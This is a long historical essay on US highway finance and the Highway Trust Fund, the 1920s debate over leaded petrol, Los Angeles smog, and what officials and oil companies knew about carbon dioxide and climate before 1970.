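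President Eisenhower argued for the interstate highway network in a message to Congress in February 1955. He said that road accidents killed more than 36,000 people a year and that poor roads added more than $5 billion a year to the cost of running vehicles. He also said that people would need to leave the cities quickly in an atomic attack, and that growing traffic would overwhelm the existing roads.

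Congress mainly argued about how to raise the money. According to *Partisanship and Permanence*, a history of the dispute, Republicans wanted to borrow by selling bonds, while Democrats wanted to pay from taxes to avoid interest. The Democrats won. The Federal Highway Administration's *FHWA By Day* reports that the Federal-Aid Highway Act, which Eisenhower signed on 29 June 1956, provided for 41,000 miles of road and authorised $25 billion of federal money over 13 years. Congress raised the petrol tax from two cents a gallon to three and put the revenue, with other taxes on road users, into a new Highway Trust Fund.

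The federal government paid 90 per cent of the cost of Interstate highways. A state with $1 million to spend could get a $10 million stretch of Interstate, but only a $2 million road under the older arrangement, which split costs equally. It offered nothing comparable for city buses or trains until the 1960s. So even if drivers across the country paid for the whole network, the formula gave each state a strong reason to choose an Interstate over other roads or public transport.

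None of Eisenhower's four reasons concerned air quality. But in July 1955 the same Congress that would later pass the highway act approved the first federal air pollution law, which paid for research and left control to the states. By then a chemist in Los Angeles had shown how exhaust forms smog. Members of Congress had reason to know that dirty air was a national problem, but their vote for research does not show that anyone raised it in the highway debate.

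### Did drivers pay their way?

People who deny that American highways were subsidised usually point to the Highway Trust Fund. In 1951 Congress adopted the principle that people who receive a particular federal service should pay for it where possible. Davis and Higgins (2026), in *The Last Exit*, describe the 1956 highway taxes as an early application of that principle.

For decades, user taxes and interest covered the fund's spending. Jeff Davis, the same transport analyst, told a House committee that the taxes came to $676 billion in the fund's first 50 years, only $7 billion less than it spent, and that interest more than covered the difference. The Congressional Research Service, looking only at the highway part of the fund, puts the turning point slightly earlier. It finds that revenue roughly matched or exceeded spending until 2000 and fell short every year from 2001.

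The table combines Davis's figures with the totals through September 2025 in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Highway Trust Fund 101*. The amounts are not adjusted for inflation, which gives recent years more weight in the totals.

| Period | User taxes | Spending | Share covered by user taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 years | $676 billion | $683 billion | 99% |
| Since then, to September 2025 | $769 billion | $1,007 billion | 76% |

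In 2026 user taxes will cover only about 60 per cent of spending, according to Davis and Higgins. Congress has not raised the petrol tax since 1993. The rate for the trust fund is now 18.3 cents a gallon, six times the 1956 rate, but prices have risen twelvefold. Cars also use less fuel per mile. If a car in 1956 burned seven gallons per 100 miles, as the average car did in the mid-1960s, its driver paid 21 cents in federal tax over that distance, or about $2.50 in today's money. A driver whose car uses four gallons over the same distance now pays 73 cents, about 70 per cent less in real terms.

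Since 2008, Congress has used $272 billion from general taxes to fill the gap. Some accounts put the total above $275 billion because they include $3.7 billion from a separate fund for cleaning up leaking fuel tanks. As the Eno Center for Transportation's *Maintain Current Spending Levels Without Increasing Trust Fund Tax Revenues* (2026) points out, drivers had paid that $3.7 billion in fuel tax, so the lower figure better measures what other taxpayers contributed. If Congress keeps filling the gap this way for another five years, the total will reach $398 billion by 2031.

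Highways received $212 billion of the rescue money and public transport about $60 billion, according to the list in Eno Center for Transportation's *Special Transfers to the Highway Trust Fund by Acts of Congress* (2015), which a later edition extends to 2021. Public transport, which the trust fund has supported since the 1980s, also receives 2.86 cents of the tax on each gallon, worth roughly $5 billion a year. Giving all of that tax money to roads since 2008 would have covered less than half of the highway shortfall, which motoring groups often blame on public transport.

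Congress shows little sign of returning to the 1956 principle. A House bill would charge owners of electric cars $130 a year and owners of hybrids $35, without changing fuel taxes. The bill would also raise spending, so the Congressional Budget Office expects the highway shortfall by 2031 to be $99.5 billion with it and $86 billion without it, as Roll Call's *CBO* (2026) reports. In September, Congress extended the existing programmes only until 11 December 2026, according to APTA's *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026). The same month, some House conservatives pushed to suspend fuel taxes because war had raised petrol prices. Roll Call's *Gas tax holiday bill on ice despite House rule fracas* (2026) reports that they failed to get a vote.

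However, this subsidy is modest for each driver. Davis and Higgins calculate that an annual fee of $120 on every vehicle would close the gap. For a car driven 12,000 miles a year, that is one cent a mile, which is unlikely to change how much many people drive. The subsidy also may not benefit only motorists, because people without cars depend on roads for deliveries, buses and ambulances.

Much of the cost of driving also falls outside the trust fund. The fund covers federal spending, while local governments pay for most ordinary streets, largely from property and other general taxes. Land under a street yields no property tax, and the city charges drivers no rent for it. Many cities required builders to provide parking with new homes and shops. The cost went into rents and prices, so people who did not drive helped pay for it. Drivers' insurance covers part of the cost of accidents, but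 not all of the harm to pedestrians and cyclists.

The same dollar of fuel tax cannot pay for both roads and the damage from exhaust. Federal and state fuel taxes together average about 14 cents a litre, while the IMF puts climate damage alone at about 20 cents a litre. If the taxes count as payment for roads, they offset none of that damage, and the implicit subsidy is larger than the IMF's method indicates. If they count against the damage instead, other taxpayers are paying for the roads.

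Federal spending on the Interstates included little explicit subsidy until about 2000, because drivers as a group paid for it. The 1916 spending on farm roads was an explicit subsidy because the money came from taxpayers in general, and the transfers since 2008 are also explicit subsidies. The implicit subsidy continued throughout this period.

A road can increase pollution even if drivers pay its full cost. Millard-Ball and Guerra (2024) note in *Should environmentalists support the gasoline tax?* that fuel taxes reduce driving, but in 1956 Congress reserved the revenue for building roads that made driving faster and easier. Whether the tax or the roads had the larger effect depends on how much extra traffic the new roads created, which the Highway Trust Fund's accounts do not record.

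## What governments knew about car exhaust

Governments permitted leaded petrol without subsidising it, but they did subsidise roads and cars, and every extra mile people drove put more lead into the air. There is unusually good evidence of what officials knew about the fuel. In 1925 the American government called a conference on whether it was safe, and a stenographer recorded what the doctors and manufacturers told each other.

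### Warnings before the first sale

An engine gets more work out of petrol if it compresses the fuel and air more before the spark. In the cars of the 1910s, higher compression made the fuel burn too violently, with a noise called knock. Charles Kettering, the head of research at General Motors, looked for an additive to stop it. His account of the search is in the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). Petrol needed 3 per cent of iodine or 2 per cent of aniline, an industrial chemical, to stop the knock, but only about one part in 1,300 of tetraethyl lead. Kettering thought the new fuel would allow engines to be at least 50 per cent more efficient. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to market it, and sales began on 1 February 1923.

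In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the assistant surgeon general that a lead additive for gasoline might be "a serious menace to the public health", because lead dust would probably hang in the air of busy streets. The assistant surgeon general wanted experiments, but the director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and suggested relying on the industry for data. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) traces this exchange through the files of the Public Health Service.

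In December the surgeon general, Hugh Cumming, asked the chairman of DuPont, which was to manufacture the compound, whether anyone had considered its effect on public health. Kettering's assistant Thomas Midgley replied that the companies had considered it seriously but had no experimental data. He still expected the average street to contain too little lead to detect.

General Motors then paid the U.S. Bureau of Mines to test exhaust on animals. The company's control over the results grew with each contract. In September 1923 the bureau agreed not to issue progress reports to the press. By June 1924 it had to submit manuscripts to the company for comment, and that August the Ethyl corporation asked for and got the right to approve them. The bureau's staff avoided the word "lead" in their letters, in case newspapers got hold of them.

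In late October 1924, five of the 49 workers at Standard Oil's plant in Bayway, New Jersey, died after making concentrated tetraethyl lead. The compound poisoned another 35, who had tremors, hallucinations and other signs of nerve damage. Counts of the dead vary. *Ethyl lead gas history* gives seven deaths at Bayway, ten at a DuPont plant and at least two at General Motors' site in Dayton, Ohio, but a speaker at the 1925 conference put the total at 11.

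New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded gasoline. The day after the fifth death among workers poisoned at the Bayway refinery, the Bureau of Mines published preliminary findings that animals had breathed the exhaust without apparent harm. Cecil Drinker, a professor of public health at Harvard, told the bureau that its report was inadequate.

The deaths were weaker evidence about exhaust than the newspapers implied. The men had absorbed the undiluted liquid through their skin and lungs, while a driver or pedestrian would be exposed only to the traces of lead left after an engine had burned the fuel. Nobody had studied whether those traces would do harm over many years.

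### The conference of May 1925

The Ethyl corporation suspended sales on 5 May, two weeks before the conference. Rosner and Markowitz write that the company announced the suspension at the end of the conference, but Detroit's health commissioner, Henry Vaughan, had already reminded the delegates there that the fuel was off the market.

Cumming opened the meeting on 20 May by explaining that no federal law let the Public Health Service control shipments of tetraethyl lead between states, even if it proved harmful. Only states and cities had that power. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, pointed out that federal chemists could have regulated petrol if it were a food, and he asked for a law to close the gap. Cumming could investigate and advise, but he had to rely on the manufacturers' promise to withdraw the fuel if it turned out to be dangerous.

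Henderson also estimated how much lead a person would breathe in New York. He and a colleague had already measured carbon monoxide in the city's streets and found about one part in 10,000. From the composition of leaded exhaust, he calculated that each litre of carbon monoxide would come with 1.4 milligrams of lead. A man breathing 4,500 litres of street air in ten hours would take in 0.45 litres of carbon monoxide and so about 0.6 milligrams of lead, which Henderson rounded down to half a milligram. He cited an estimate that one milligram a day, twice his own figure, would almost certainly cause lead poisoning. Henderson assumed that all the lead left the exhaust pipe and stayed in the air as long as the carbon monoxide did, so his figure was closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

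Alice Hamilton of Harvard, one of the country's leading experts on industrial poisons, stressed that lead builds up slowly and rarely causes striking symptoms. She knew of no lead trade that employers had made completely safe, even with doctors on the premises. "But how are you going to control the whole country?" she asked. She wanted the chemists to find a substitute, and pointed out that British chemists had done so during the war. By 1917, when Britain badly needed planes, they had replaced an aircraft varnish that had killed 12 factory workers.

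Joseph Aub, also of Harvard, calculated that adding lead to the roughly 15 billion gallons of petrol Americans were about to burn in a year would spread 50,000 tons of lead across the country. He thought the manufacturers should first prove that this would not poison anyone, though he did not claim to know that it would.

Kettering defended the lead additive by arguing that the country needed to save fuel. Frank Howard, speaking for the Ethyl Corporation, called it an "apparent gift of God" and thought it would be a blunder to give it up because of fears. Naval officers also liked it. One felt fine after spending ten hours leaning over the side of an aircraft in the exhaust of leaded fuel.

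### Kehoe's rule

Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati doctor whom General Motors had hired to investigate the poisonings at Dayton, stated the companies' position most clearly. He promised that if anyone could show that leaded petrol was an actual danger to the public, the companies would stop distributing it "from that moment". Until then, he argued, nobody should discard such a useful product on the basis of opinions.

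Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, argues that the regulation of lead was shaped for nearly four decades by the principle that companies could sell a product until someone proved it harmful. Historians call this the Kehoe rule. The companies would have been right to sell leaded petrol if it was harmless, but if it was harmful, the public would bear the damage during the long time it took to prove it. In a letter to the Bureau of Mines, Henderson proposed the opposite rule, that nobody should put such a substance into general use until its makers had proved it harmless.

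Henderson's version would also have been hard to apply, since no experiment can prove that a substance will never harm anyone. Most of the public health officials at the conference were not ready to ban a product on suspicion. Vaughan, who was also president of the American Public Health Association, found nothing in the statistics of large cities to justify a ban.

But those statistics were a poor test because Americans had used the fuel for only 27 months. Henderson also doubted that one ordinary doctor in a thousand would recognise mild poisoning from inhaled lead. He had seen doctors in Danbury, Connecticut, fail to diagnose mercury poisoning in hat makers whose hands shook too much to lift a glass of water. Kehoe's rule could protect the public only if someone with no stake in the result looked for the harm.

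The conference came close to demanding that sales stop until a committee had reported, as New York State's health commissioner had moved. The company's representatives objected to what they saw as a threat, because they had already stopped sales voluntarily. The delegates instead praised the suspension as wise and asked Cumming to appoint seven experts to carry out a publicly funded investigation.

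### The committee's 252 men

The committee had about seven months. It decided to examine men in Dayton and Cincinnati, where motorists had used leaded petrol longest and some businesses still had stocks of it. The U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) describes the study. Government doctors tested 252 men in five groups. They gave each man a random number so that the people examining him and analysing his samples did not know which fuel he used. They measured the lead in his faeces and counted red blood cells with stippling, the dark specks that lead can cause.

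| Group | Men | Lead in faeces | Men with stippled cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers using ordinary petrol | 36 | Small amounts | 12% |
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 | About the same | 12% |
| Garage and filling-station workers, ordinary petrol | 21 | Slightly more | More than among drivers |
| Garage and filling-station workers, leaded petrol | 57 | More again; 15% of men over 0.3 mg per gram of ash | More again |
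| Factory workers exposed to lead dust | 61 | Over 80% of men above that level | Over 90% |

None of the drivers or garage workers had recognisable lead poisoning. The garage workers who handled leaded petrol had absorbed somewhat more lead than the others, and those with the heaviest exposure had absorbed the most.

Measurements in the garages suggested that Henderson's estimate was too high. At busy times, the air in a Dayton garage that used leaded petrol contained 0.32 milligrams of lead per ten cubic metres, twice as much as in a garage that did not. A man breathing that air for ten hours would take in about 0.14 milligrams, whereas Henderson had predicted 2.5 milligrams. However, the investigators took few samples, and their instruments may have missed some of the finest particles.

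This was a careful study for its time, but it could not settle the question. It examined only working men, not children, and they had typically been exposed for only about two years. The men who used ordinary petrol drove around Dayton, where other cars had burned leaded petrol since 1923, so both groups of drivers breathed much the same street air. Comparing the drivers could therefore reveal the effect of a man's own fuel but not the effect of exhaust from other cars.

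The committee reported in January 1926 that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided that states regulated it. But it warned that wider use might create conditions "very different from those studied by us", and that even slight storage of lead in the body might eventually cause chronic disease. It said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the surgeon general to ask Congress for money to continue it.

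The research lapsed, at least as a public project. Kehoe argued that since the committee had found no immediate danger, the industry should pay for further studies, under the Public Health Service's supervision, and the service agreed. Kehoe's *An Appraisal of the Lead Hazards*, written in the early 1930s, moved the dangers of manufacture into the appendices and treated the public's exposure as a separate matter. The distinction was sound, but Kehoe was by then medical director of the Ethyl corporation. According to Nriagu, the lead industry built Kehoe's laboratory, paid his salary and financed most of his research. Kehoe described the laboratory as the only source of new information on safe levels of lead.

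### Whether there was another way to stop the knock

Hamilton did not believe that lead was the only cure for knock, and Kettering's own evidence supported her. He told the conference that alcohols and benzol, a coal product that is mostly benzene, also allowed high compression. *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* (Kovarik, 1994) draws on General Motors files that became public only in 1991. Kettering had patented a mixture of half benzene and half petrol. He also thought ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, was the likely fuel of the future, because geologists expected American oil to run out within a few decades. Kovarik concludes that Kettering saw lead as a way to bring in high-compression engines, which could later switch to alcohol. Kettering lost that argument inside the company once oil turned out to be plentiful and lead profitable.

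Other historians have more or less taken the choice of lead for granted. Stuart Leslie's biography of Kettering treats alcohol as an illusory goal, and the Ethyl Corporation's official history describes lead as the only solution. Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology, admired the search as a fine piece of planned research. Historians disagree partly because no public archive holds Kettering's or Midgley's laboratory notebooks.

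Alcohol could probably have replaced lead in a premium fuel at first, but not in every car. It contains less energy than petrol, and an effective blend might be 10 to 50 per cent alcohol. Americans were burning 12 billion gallons of petrol a year in 1925, and adding 20 per cent of alcohol to all of it would have taken 2.4 billion gallons, far more than American distilleries could make. But motorists had bought only 300 million gallons of leaded petrol in the 27 months before the suspension. A 20 per cent blend on that scale would have needed 60 million gallons of alcohol, which is much more plausible.

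Officials could also have allowed leaded fuel only where its advantages were greatest. Henderson told the conference that ending sales to the public need not affect aircraft. Ordinary cars already ran without lead, though less efficiently, with less power and less prospect of improvement. The conference never compared these disadvantages with the harm leaded fuel could do if it proved unsafe.

### Clair Patterson and the meaning of normal

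For decades, researchers judged lead exposure by comparing people with one another. Kehoe told the 1925 conference that he had found lead in the bodily waste of men from Columbus, Ohio, where nobody sold leaded petrol. He later argued that such lead was normal and that the body could cope with it, which could make a little more seem unimportant.

In 1956 Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, used lead isotopes to calculate the age of the Earth. He had to keep stray lead out of his samples, and he found it almost everywhere. By 1965, according to *Translating Analytical Techniques in Geochemistry to Environmental Health*, he had found lead pollution from the air in deep-ocean sediments and high mountain snow. That year he argued that typical Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as their bodies would contain naturally, which meant that the lead in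 Kehoe's comparison groups could be common without being natural.

Later measurements support Patterson's point. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* gives the estimated preindustrial level of lead in blood as 0.016 micrograms per decilitre (a tenth of a litre). In a survey from 1976 to 1980, 99.8 per cent of young American children had more than 5 micrograms per decilitre, over 300 times the preindustrial estimate.

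To some extent, governments really did not know that lead from car exhaust harmed children. *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood* notes that laboratories could not routinely measure the small amounts of lead involved until the late 1960s or early 1970s. In 1943 two Boston doctors, Randolph Byers and Elizabeth Lord, reported that 19 of 20 children who had survived lead poisoning did badly at school, but those children had been visibly ill. According to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, the first convincing evidence that low exposure reduces IQ came in 1979.

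According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead from Gasoline*, many doctors in the 1960s and early 1970s associated childhood lead poisoning mainly with old paint. Some feared that a campaign against lead in petrol would take money and attention away from repairing dilapidated housing. Their concern was reasonable and had nothing to do with loyalty to the oil companies.

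By the early 1970s American cars were emitting more than 270,000 tons of lead a year, over five times Aub's figure. Americans were driving more and by then burned about 100 billion gallons of petrol a year, for which his arithmetic gives roughly that amount of lead.

The phase-out began partly to protect catalytic converters, the devices that clean other pollutants from exhaust. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* explains that new American cars needed unleaded petrol from 1975 because lead ruined the converters. Federal regulators had also ordered refiners to reduce lead on health grounds. In 1975 an industry author still followed Kehoe's rule, then 50 years old, and maintained that scientific evidence did not support the claim that lead in petrol was a public health hazard. Most rich countries ended sales of leaded petrol for cars by about 2000. Algeria,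 the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021, according to DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021).

Michael McFarland and colleagues made the best-known estimate of the damage in the United States in 2022. They used national blood surveys that began in 1976 and estimated earlier exposure from leaded petrol use. They then applied results from other studies on how IQ falls as blood lead rises. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* reports their conclusion that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points, an average of roughly 2.6 points each. People born in the 1960s and 1970s lost far more.

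The total depends on assumptions, partly because nobody measured lead in the blood of a national sample of children in 1950. Some of the loss came from lead in paint and pipes, which a blood test cannot distinguish from lead in petrol. The link between lead and IQ comes from studies that had to adjust for poverty, parents' education and other differences between families. These problems could change the total a good deal, but the harm is probably real, since researchers have found the same relationship in several countries.

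### Smog from sunlight

People knew lead was a poison and argued about the dose, but they felt the effects of smog for years without knowing which chemical caused them or where it came from.

In October 1948 a layer of warm air trapped fumes from a zinc works and a steel mill over Donora, a Pennsylvania valley town of about 14,000 people. Over five days, about 20 people died and almost 6,000 fell ill. It was the first American disaster to draw national attention to dirty air, and cars had little to do with it. Public Health Service investigators went from house to house asking about symptoms but could not blame a single pollutant. They suspected sulphur dioxide in combination with particles. The disaster showed that air pollution could kill quickly, as London's smog did on a larger scale in 1952, but neither gave anyone a reason to suspect petrol engines.

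Los Angeles had a different kind of smog from coal-burning cities. It stung the eyes, damaged crops and cracked rubber, and it was worst on sunny days. When a thick haze settled on the city in July 1943, officials blamed a factory that made an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Changes at the plant did not end the smog, and neither did later controls on sulphur dioxide, which seemed the obvious cause to anyone familiar with coal smoke.

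Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, mixed petrol vapour with nitrogen dioxide and exposed the mixture to sunlight. It produced ozone, which cracked bent strips of rubber just as the city's air did. Plants exposed to similar mixtures developed the damage that farmers had seen in their fields. He published his explanation of the city's air pollution in 1952.

Later researchers filled in the chemistry, which works as a cycle. Sunlight splits nitrogen dioxide into nitric oxide and a free oxygen atom, which joins ordinary oxygen to make ozone. Normally the ozone would soon react with the nitric oxide and disappear, but fragments of petrol vapour turn the nitric oxide back into nitrogen dioxide, so the ozone accumulates. Cars emitted both nitrogen oxides from combustion and vapour from unburned fuel. Refineries and storage tanks also leaked vapour, so Haagen-Smit's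 work threatened the oil companies as well as the carmakers.

The oil companies had paid the Stanford Research Institute to study smog since the late 1940s, and its scientists disputed Haagen-Smit's results. The carmakers got involved later. In 1953 Kenneth Hahn, a member of the Los Angeles County board of supervisors, asked Ford what it was doing about exhaust. A Ford spokesman replied that the company's engineers believed the fumes dispersed quickly and did "not present an air pollution problem". Later that year the manufacturers set up a joint committee on exhaust, and in the mid-1950s research by an industry-backed foundation supported Haagen-Smit's results. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the manufacturers of conspiring since 1953 to delay pollution controls. They settled without admitting it, so no court decided how much of the delay was deliberate.

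Some of the early scepticism was understandable. Los Angeles had an unusual amount of sunshine, a ring of mountains and more cars than almost any other city, so an engineer in Detroit could accept all of Haagen-Smit's experiments and still think the problem was peculiar to southern California. Californian politicians did not want to wait. Senator Thomas Kuchel was one of the main sponsors of the 1955 air pollution law, which authorised $5 million a year. The 1956 highway act authorised almost 400 times as much per year.

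Congress first ordered a federal study of the health effects of car exhaust in 1960, 34 years after the 1926 committee asked for research on motor fuels.

### How much officials could have known

Between the first federal road grants and the Interstates, knowledge of exhaust improved a great deal, though unevenly.

| Harm | In 1925 | In 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide poisoning | Known; Henderson had measured the gas in streets and garages | Known |
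| Slow lead poisoning of the public | Suspected; officials had received warnings since 1922 | Suspected, with little independent research |
| Lower IQ from small amounts of lead | Unknown | Unknown, though doctors had seen learning problems in children who survived poisoning |
| Ozone smog | Unknown | Known in Los Angeles; the industry had disputed it |
| Early death from fine particles in exhaust | Unknown | Unknown, though coal smoke was under suspicion |

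When Congress voted for farm roads in 1916, it could not have considered leaded petrol, because nobody had invented it yet. The members who voted for the Interstates had much less excuse for ignoring exhaust. They could not have predicted that lead would lower IQ, but Haagen-Smit had already explained how exhaust formed smog. They could have funded a study of exhaust along with the roads, for a tiny fraction of the cost, without first deciding who was right about its harms.

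## What was known about carbon dioxide and climate

Cars also emit carbon dioxide, and scientists were studying its effect on climate before there was a car industry. In 1896 the Swedish physicist Svante Arrhenius calculated how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide increased. Most scientists doubted the idea until the 1950s, and there was no widely accepted range for the warming until 1979. Governments and oil companies heard about the research during these decades, usually as one concern among many.

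### The first calculations

Sunlight passes easily through air, but the warm ground gives off heat as infrared radiation, some of which carbon dioxide absorbs, as John Tyndall showed in 1859. In *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature*, Arrhenius calculated how changing the amount of carbon dioxide would affect the temperature of the ground. He used an American astronomer's measurements of infrared radiation from the Moon, which reached the instrument through varying amounts of carbon dioxide and water vapour. For each band of latitude, he worked out by hand how warm the ground must get before it lost as much heat as it received. He allowed for the fact that warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps still more heat. He calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide would cause 5 to 6°C of warming.

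Crawford's *Arrhenius' 1896 Model* places Arrhenius's calculation in the scientific debates of its time about what caused the ice ages. Warming from burning coal was a side issue. Arrhenius thought noticeable warming would take thousands of years at the 1896 rate of burning, though a decade later he reduced his estimate to centuries. He did not expect the warming to do harm.

Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer, argued that the warming had already begun. Callendar (1938), in *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature*, estimated that people had added 150 billion tons of carbon dioxide to the air in half a century and that three-quarters of it was still there. He calculated that this was warming the world by 0.003°C a year. Records from 200 weather stations showed a rise of about 0.005°C a year, so carbon dioxide could explain about 60 per cent of it.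 However, this did not rule out a natural cause, and from the 1940s world temperatures stayed roughly level for three decades.

Callendar welcomed the warming, so a government that believed everything in his paper would have had another reason to subsidise coal. In the closing passage, reprinted in Raw Story's *How the burning of fossil fuels was linked to a warming world*, he thought "the return of the deadly glaciers should be delayed indefinitely" and expected the warming to help farmers in the far north and make plants grow faster.

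### Why most scientists doubted it

In 1900 another Swedish physicist, Knut Ångström, found in a laboratory experiment that a small amount of carbon dioxide absorbed nearly all the radiation the gas could absorb, so adding more seemed to make little difference. Water vapour, which is far more abundant in the air, also absorbs radiation at many of the same wavelengths.

Arrhenius replied in 1901 that Ångström had treated the atmosphere as a single uniform layer. The upper air is very dry, so water vapour does not hide the effect of carbon dioxide there, and much of the Earth's heat escapes to space from that height. With more carbon dioxide, the heat escapes from a higher level, where the air is colder and gives off less radiation. The planet then loses less heat than it receives, and it warms until the two balance again. Arrhenius was right, but scientists had few measurements of the upper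 air to check his argument against. The American physicist E. O. Hulburt supported him in 1931, although he too wanted more work on the overlap with water vapour.

Scientists expected the sea to absorb most of the extra gas, since it holds about 50 times as much carbon as the air. Callendar objected that surface water mixes with deep water so slowly that the absorption would take centuries. His evidence for a rise in carbon dioxide came from old measurements of uneven quality, and he had to choose which ones to trust.

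### From theory to measurement

Gilbert Plass, an American physicist, answered Ångström's objection in the mid-1950s. The US Navy had funded his research on infrared radiation, which was useful for weather forecasting and heat-seeking missiles. Better instruments showed that the absorption bands of carbon dioxide and water vapour were made up of many narrow lines with gaps between them, so neither gas fully blocked the effect of the other. In 1956 Plass calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by 3.6°C. His figure is close to modern estimates, but partly by luck, because he held clouds and water vapour constant.

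*Climate Change and the Clean Air Act of 1970 Part I* (Oreskes, Lanier-Christensen and colleagues, 2023) reports that Plass had "no doubt" that carbon dioxide would eventually have a large effect on climate. In 1959 he predicted that people would have released more than a trillion tons of it by 2000, warming the world by 2°C. His emissions forecast was about right, but warming came more slowly than he expected, reaching less than 1°C by 2000.

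Roger Revelle and Hans Suess, of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, studied how much of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels the ocean absorbs. Fossil fuels are so old that their carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, has decayed. Burning them therefore dilutes the carbon-14 in the air, and tree rings record the dilution. Revelle and Suess found so little dilution that the sea must have taken up most of the fossil carbon. But Revelle realised that the chemistry of seawater limits how much more it can hold. Carbon dioxide in the air must rise by about 10 per cent to raise the carbon in surface water by 1 per cent.

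Roger Revelle and Hans Suess's 1957 paper is famous for describing fuel burning as a "large scale geophysical experiment", but it was otherwise cautious. They thought the increase in atmospheric carbon dioxide was still small, though it might become significant within decades if fuel use kept growing exponentially. Revelle had been bolder a year earlier in *Time* magazine, where he suggested that burning fuel could have "a violent effect on the earth's climate".

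Scientists lacked a reliable record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Charles Keeling, then at the California Institute of Technology, took air samples in forests, deserts and mountains in 1955 and 1956. Afternoon air nearly always contained about 310 parts per million of the gas, although earlier work had led him to expect large differences between places. This consistency meant that measurements at one remote site could represent a large part of the world. In 1958 he began continuous measurements on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, and by 1965 they clearly showed that the concentration was rising.

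Keeling summarised the evidence in 1969. Carbon dioxide was increasing by about 0.7 parts per million a year and had risen roughly 10 per cent since 1850. About 40 per cent of the gas from fossil fuels had stayed in the air. He wrote that no atmospheric scientist doubted that a large enough change in carbon dioxide would affect the climate, but that opinions on the danger were "widely divergent". He expected most people then alive to die without noticing a problem.

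### The Charney report

In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences asked a group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney to judge how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The group compared computer simulations by two teams, whose results ran from about 2 to 4°C. It added a margin of roughly half a degree at each end and estimated warming of 1.5 to 4.5°C, with 3°C most likely. Much of the uncertainty came from clouds, which can cool the ground by reflecting sunlight or warm it by trapping heat.

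Each doubling adds about the same amount of warming, a rule that Arrhenius had already found. If *S* is the warming from one doubling, the eventual warming from any increase is:

warming = *S* × log₂(new concentration ÷ old concentration)

A 25 per cent increase is about 0.32 of a doubling on this scale, so Charney's range gives 0.5 to 1.4°C of warming. The range was wide, but the group found no reason to expect negligible changes in climate. It also warned that the oceans could delay the warming by decades. In the foreword, the meteorologist Verner Suomi wrote that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

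### What reached the American government

Revelle told Congress about carbon dioxide in March 1956, three months before President Eisenhower signed the highway act. He was asking a House appropriations subcommittee to fund the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide programme of measurements. He said burning fuel might warm the climate enough to open the Arctic Ocean to shipping, giving the Soviet Union a long usable coast. In 1957 he told Congress that warming could turn southern California and Texas into deserts. He presented these as possibilities worth studying, and Congress paid for the research.

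In 1965, the President's Science Advisory Committee published a report on pollution. A panel chaired by Revelle, with Keeling as a member, wrote the section on carbon dioxide. According to Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate denial, the panel started from a United Nations forecast of fuel use and assumed that a fixed share of the carbon dioxide emitted would stay in the air. It projected an increase of about 25 per cent by 2000, compared with an actual rise of about 30 per cent.

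The panel was much less sure of the consequences. Physics Today quotes its conclusion that the increase "may be sufficient to produce measurable and perhaps marked changes in climate". The panel gave a possible warming of 0.6 to 4°C and hoped that computers would soon narrow the range. The remedy it discussed was scattering reflective particles over the oceans, and it did not propose burning less fuel.

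The Clean Air Act of 1970 still governs American air pollution, so how much Congress knew about carbon dioxide and climate by then became a legal question. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the act covered carbon dioxide but remarked that climate science had been "in its infancy" in 1970. Oreskes and colleagues searched the archives of senators, agencies and the White House to show that this was misleading. They found that in 1970 an aide to President Nixon called a draft report on human changes to the climate "particularly hairy". Senator Edmund Muskie, the act's main sponsor, warned the Senate that uncontrolled air pollution could "threaten irreversible atmospheric and climatic changes". According to Grist, an environmental news site, Oreskes also found more than 100 earlier congressional hearings that touched on carbon dioxide and the greenhouse effect.

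These documents show that Congress could have known, but they are weaker evidence of how much members cared. Muskie's staff, for example, kept a newsletter about environmental dangers, but the file does not show whether he read it. The act also lists effects on "climate" among the harms of pollution, yet Congress set no limit on carbon dioxide. Harvard Gazette's *Did lawmakers know role of fossil fuels in climate change* (2024) quotes Oreskes as saying that much of the early science "got lost, forgotten, or buried", which may explain why the judges knew so little about it.

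### What reached the oil companies

Oil and car companies helped to pay for Keeling's first measurements, though they were interested in smog. In 1953 business leaders in Los Angeles had set up the Air Pollution Foundation, and the companies were among its main donors. Its trustees included Charles Kettering, who had led the search for leaded petrol. The foundation wanted to know how much of the city's pollution came from fossil fuels and how much from backyard rubbish fires. Fossil carbon contains a different mix of isotopes from the carbon in rubbish, so measuring carbon dioxide in the air might help to distinguish the two sources.

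Samuel Epstein, who supervised Keeling at Caltech, applied for the money in November 1954. He mentioned that changes in carbon dioxide could affect the climate and "may ultimately prove of considerable significance to civilization". The foundation approved $13,814. DeSmog's *New Evidence Reveals Fossil Fuel Industry Sponsored Climate Science in 1954* (2024) describes the grant as the earliest known case of the industry funding climate science.

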